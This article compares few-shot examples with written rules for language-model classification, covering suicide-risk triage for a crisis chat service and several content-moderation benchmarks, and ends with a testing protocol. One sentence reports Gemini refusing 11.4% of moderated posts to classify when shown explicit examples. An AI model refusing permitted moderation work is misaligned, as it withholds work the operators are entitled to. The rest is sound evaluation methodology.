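*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how examples can move a threshold. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each of 100 young people who had contacted a German crisis chat service. The questions covered risk factors such as hopelessness and earlier attempts, and a weighted sum of the answers placed each person in one of four risk levels. The few-shot prompts added positive and negative examples. Four trained counsellors gave the reference ratings.

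At the most deterministic setting, Mixtral without examples correctly identified 93% of the low-risk cases but also labelled 51% of the other cases low-risk. With examples, it correctly identified only 50% of the low-risk cases and labelled 8% of the others low-risk. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 both times. The examples made the model assign higher risk levels without making it better at separating low-risk cases from the rest.

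For this category, a false positive is a person at higher risk whom the model calls low-risk. The few-shot examples reduced these errors, so the model might overlook fewer people, but it would refer more people unnecessarily. Thomas and colleagues describe the result as useful because fewer false positives mean fewer unnecessary interventions, but the opposite is true here. A crisis service might well prefer this result, depending on how it weighs missed cases against unnecessary referrals.

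Balanced accuracy is an imperfect test for a moved threshold, because it can rise when a model moves from an extreme threshold to a moderate one. Signal detection theory offers a better, if rough, measure. Suppose the evidence a model uses follows a normal curve for positive cases and another of equal width for negative ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

```
d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)
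```

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

The table applies this to several of the results above, listing the figures without examples first. The Mixtral rates are as published. The others are approximate because they are calculated from published averages and the share of positive cases.

| Positive class and model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d′ |
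|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Roman Urdu, GPT-3.5 | 95 → 88 | 67 → 92 | 81 → 90 | 2.1 → 2.6 |
| Depression, GPT-4o | 90 → 74 | 54 → 77 | 72 → 75 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Depression, GPT-3.5 | 63 → 85 | 83 → 55 | 73 → 70 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| High suicide risk, GPT-3.5 | 35 → 76 | 92 → 64 | 64 → 70 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Low suicide risk, Mixtral | 93 → 50 | 49 → 92 | 71 → 71 | 1.5 → 1.4 |

In the four clinical rows, the error rates change greatly but d′ hardly changes. GPT-3.5's gain on suicide risk, the largest in the patient study, is close to what a shift in the decision threshold alone would produce. On depression, the examples made GPT-4o flag fewer patients and GPT-3.5 flag more, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from the prompt alone. Only the Roman Urdu result suggests clearly better discrimination, and d′ there falls from 2.6 to about 2.3 without the ten leaked comments.

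Mixtral may have improved somewhat at the higher risk levels. Its sensitivity for high-risk cases rose from 5% to 48%, while specificity fell from 93% to 70%. Balanced accuracy increased from 0.49 to 0.59, but the confidence intervals overlap. "High" also sits between "moderate" and "very high", so a general rise in the model's ratings can move cases from "moderate" to "high" and from "high" to "very high".

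Moving the threshold can still be valuable. Mixtral without examples missed nearly everyone at high risk, which no crisis service could accept. But if the threshold is the problem, a service can often correct it more predictably by having the model give a graded risk score and choosing the cutoff on labelled cases. To test whether examples do more than move the threshold, the service could set the cutoffs so that the false alarm rate is the same with and without examples, then compare how many high-risk people each version catches.

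## Bluesky moderation: written rules or past decisions

A team that wants a model to apply its moderation policy can write more of the policy into the prompt or show the model moderators' past decisions. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts with the written policy and 0.59 with past decisions. Both figures rest on about two dozen unsafe posts, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

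### Four sets of posts and two kinds of prompt

Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000. Two of the researchers judged every post independently, and a third ruled on the remaining disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator.

| Set | Where the posts came from | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All public posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% |
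| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets | 0% |

The fullest written prompt had about 3,000 words. It defined labels such as "rude", "threat" and "self-harm", gave Bluesky's reasons for moderating, and specified what each label covers and excludes. For example, crude language about a situation, rather than a person or group, is not "rude". These details had the largest effect, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers compiled the details from other documents, including those of the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

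The other kind of prompt showed ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each of nine labels for harmful content, plus ten safe posts. To save space, it left out all of the policy except the short label definitions. The experiment therefore compares examples with detailed rules, and does not test whether examples help a model that already has those rules.

### The counts behind the scores

Majumdar and colleagues report only rates, but the counts can be inferred. Every recall in their results for random posts fits a total of 24 unsafe posts. The stated rate of 2.7% would mean 27 unsafe posts in 1,000, but a total of 27 can't produce the reported recalls of 0.58 and 0.62. The flagging rates likewise fit 988 scored posts rather than 1,000. The missing twelve may be videos, since the dataset card for *ModerationBench* lists video posts and the experiment covered only text and images.

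| Random posts | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 964 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B, full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

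Gemini's two scores differ by a single false alarm. GPT-5.6's scores are just as close, even though with examples it caught seven more unsafe posts and raised 25 more false alarms. With examples, Gemma caught six more unsafe posts but raised 26 more false alarms, so its F1 fell. A platform whose staff check every flagged post might still prefer the examples, because its staff would make about four unnecessary checks for each additional unsafe post caught.

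The near-moderated set, with about 340 unsafe posts, is a better test of whether the examples did more than move the threshold. On this set, Gemma's recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while its false alarm rate rose from roughly 15% to 22%. Its d′, the measure from the previous section, improved from about 2.2 to 2.8. GPT-5.6's d′ improved only from about 2.0 to 2.2, and Gemini's hardly changed.

However, Gemma's improvement may not come from the examples. The open-weight models could not take 100 posts with images at once, so the researchers split each decision into three calls, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged a post if any call did. The full-policy prompt used a single call. Having three chances to flag a post increases both correct flags and false alarms, and three narrow questions may be easier to answer than one broad one.

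Examples also cost more. For all 4,000 posts, the full policy cost $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6, while the examples behind the table above cost $113 with Gemini and $2,001 with GPT-5.6, or about 50 cents a post. Gemini also refused 11.4% of the moderated posts in the example experiments, compared with at most 0.7% under written rules, probably because some of the examples were explicit.

### Why the most similar examples did worst

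The figures above come from the best of three ways of choosing examples. Random selection took ten past decisions at random for each label. Prototypical selection took the ten posts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a post's content) were closest to the label's average. Contextual selection took the ten past decisions under each label that were most similar to each test post.

Contextual selection did the worst, although it sounds the most sensible. Averaged over ten models, the false alarm rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of random posts with the written policy, 23.1% with prototypical examples and 49.2% with contextual examples. Wrong uses of "rude" account for about half of the overall increase between the last two methods.

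Contextual selection probably did worse than the other two methods because the search returned ten posts under every label, however poor the match. For a harmless post such as "This bloody printer has eaten my homework again," the search finds the ten "rude" posts most like it, perhaps other people swearing about their day, and then does the same for eight more harmful labels. The safe examples come from organisations, which seldom swear, so a model that copies the label of the closest example will flag the post. All three methods used the same numbers of harmful and safe examples, so those numbers cannot explain the difference in performance. The methods differed in how closely the harmful examples resembled the test post.

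Errors in the examples could add to the problem. Majumdar and colleagues judged 16.3% of the moderated posts to be safe. A search for the moderated posts most similar to a harmless one may well return these, whereas the posts nearest a label's average are more likely to be clear violations.

Similar examples can work well when the search ignores labels. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, reused 3,689 of the ModerationBench posts, with written descriptions in place of images. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of writing text. For each post, they gave the models the five most similar posts, whatever their labels. AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.936 for Jev and from 0.521 to 0.661 for Laya. With this kind of search, the examples retrieved for a harmless post can be harmless too, so the mix of labels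 is informative.

That comparison favours examples in one respect, because the five posts came from the benchmark itself, where every post in the "safe" set is safe. A news outlet's post would tend to retrieve other news posts, so a model could do well by recognising which set a post came from.

### Adding past decisions to a full set of rules

Mazzoni and Failla also ran the comparison missing from the Bluesky experiment. They gave the models a full set of rules, with and without five similar past decisions, and kept the possible answers the same. In PluRule, the model decides which of a Reddit community's rules a comment breaks, if any. In HateModerate, it does the same with 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies.

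| Exactly correct decisions (%) | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and decisions | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| HateModerate | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev gained every time from past decisions, so they can convey something that the written rules did not. Laya gained little on PluRule. Its gain on HateModerate started from a very low base, because with rules alone it had flagged every violating sentence but seldom named the right violation.

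Jev could use the decisions without meaningful policy names. In HateModerate prompts that contained examples but no policy text, it was correct 52.5% of the time with arbitrary identifiers and 50.9% with the real names. It may have learned what each identifier stood for or copied the label of a very similar example.

### Researched rules and voting precedents

An April 2026 study, *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues), favoured written rules more clearly. The researchers built a program that takes a one-sentence definition of a topic such as harassment, searches the web for material on it, turns the results into rules and sorts the rules into sections. They then gave these rules to two small models and tested the models on five kinds of harmful text.

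| Average F1 | One-sentence definition | Six labelled examples | Researched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.831 |

The examples did worse than a single sentence. But they were only three unsafe and three safe posts drawn at random, which is a weak form of the method. Both models are also old. Some of the researched rules are dubious too, such as the rule that sexual messages contain fewer first-person pronouns, which the program took from a student newspaper's article about sex offenders.

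Web research also cannot uncover a company's private conventions. In a second test, on advertisements, the F1 for misleading financial claims was 0.553 with a one-sentence definition, 0.597 with rules from web research and 0.833 with the company's own expert-written section.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It describes CaseLaw, a system tested on posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNote. One model condenses each post into a short structured summary that keeps the risky phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. No language model reads these cases, so they cannot mislead one. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its stored label only if the new post is close enough. The system applies the label with the most votes, or sends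 the post to a human if no case qualifies.

To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding exemptions, such as one for legal education, that changed the correct label of one post in five. The table gives recall averaged over four risk levels.

| Average recall (%) | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with policy text | 50 | 46 |
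| Language model with retrieved examples | 65 | 54 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77 | 66 |
| CaseLaw | 84 | 83 |

Under the original policy, retrieved examples beat policy text by 15 points. Their lead shrank to about 8 points after the revision, when the examples still had their old labels. CaseLaw used relabelled cases, so its stability does not show that voting is better than putting the same cases in a prompt.

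The two studies differ mainly in how good their examples were. Wu and colleagues used six random posts, while Lu and colleagues searched tens of thousands of decisions from the same platform. Such a library takes a lot of work to build. CaseLaw's F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0% when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. It also fell to about 69% when one label had eight times as many cases as another, or when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates.

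### A test to run before adding examples

These results depend so much on the model, the policy and the choice of examples that a moderation team should test its own prompt. The test needs one set of posts from the team's platform and four versions of the prompt:

1. the rules only
2. the rules and correctly labelled examples from the platform
3. the rules and the same examples with random labels
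4. the rules and correctly labelled examples from another source

The test posts should be recent and should not appear among the examples, even as near-copies. Reviewers should label them without seeing the model's answers. They also need a rule for posts with more than one violation. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) introduce their benchmark *GMP* with such a case, a comment that uses national stereotypes to insult a politician.

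For the third version, the team can shuffle the existing labels among the examples. For the fourth, its own reviewers should relabel the posts borrowed from another platform under their own platform's rules. Otherwise, a drop in performance might come from the other platform's definition of harm rather than from unfamiliar posts. Each version with examples needs to be tested with several different sets, because results can depend on which examples are chosen.

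The rules-only prompt deserves as much care as the one with examples. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy cannot reliably control a model's decisions. They recommend checking how sensitive those decisions are to the prompt and keeping humans accountable for the outcome. If rewording the rules changes the score by three points, a two-point gain from examples is no reason to add them.

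The team should count missed violations and false alarms separately. If the model gives usable probabilities, the team can instead compare recall at equal false alarm rates, as in the crisis-service test. F1 alone can make the worse prompt look better. On one set of offensive posts, adding examples raised Laya's F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely above chance.

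| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples do no better than rules alone | The examples add nothing the model can use | Leave them out |
| Correct examples do worse | They suggest a rule that does not fit the test posts | Study the new errors and choose other examples |
| Random labels help as much as correct ones | The gain comes from the format or the kind of post shown | Describe these in words and test again |
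| Correct labels help and random ones do not | The model uses the decisions themselves | Keep the examples and relabel them whenever the policy changes |
| Examples from elsewhere help as much as the platform's own | The benefit carries over to different posts | Use a small fixed set |
| Only the platform's own examples help | The benefit depends on resemblance | Replace the examples as the platform's posts change |

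Shuffling leaves many labels correct, so a team that finds it harmless should also try reversing every label before concluding that the model ignores labels.

If no prompt is good enough, the past decisions can serve as training data instead. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on three moderation tasks at Meta. It often needed only a few hundred labelled cases to match ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

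The number of unsafe posts limits what the test can detect. Both prompts judge the same posts, so only the posts on which they disagree reveal a difference. A standard approximation for the number of unsafe posts needed is

```
n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²
```

where δ is the true difference in recall and d is the share of unsafe posts on which the two prompts disagree. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The values of d below are assumptions, and the last column uses the Bluesky rate of 24 unsafe posts in 988.

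| Difference in recall | Assumed disagreement | Unsafe posts needed | Random posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 30% | about 40 | about 1,600 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 160 | about 6,600 |
| 5 points | 20% | about 630 | about 26,000 |

The first row corresponds to Gemma's rise from 16 to 22 unsafe posts caught out of 24. An exact test of that gain gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on whether the examples also made Gemma miss posts it had caught before. With only 24 unsafe posts, even a gain this large is uncertain. False alarms are easier to compare because there are many harmless posts.

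Labelling 6,600 random posts would take most teams months. Liu and colleagues report that trained expert reviewers at Meta produce a few hundred labels a week. A team can find unsafe posts faster by searching for posts that resemble past violations. At the rate in Bluesky's near-moderated set, about 460 such posts would contain 160 unsafe ones. Recall on those posts is weak evidence of recall on new forms of abuse, so the team should add violations found in other ways, such as through user reports, and measure false alarms on a separate random sample.
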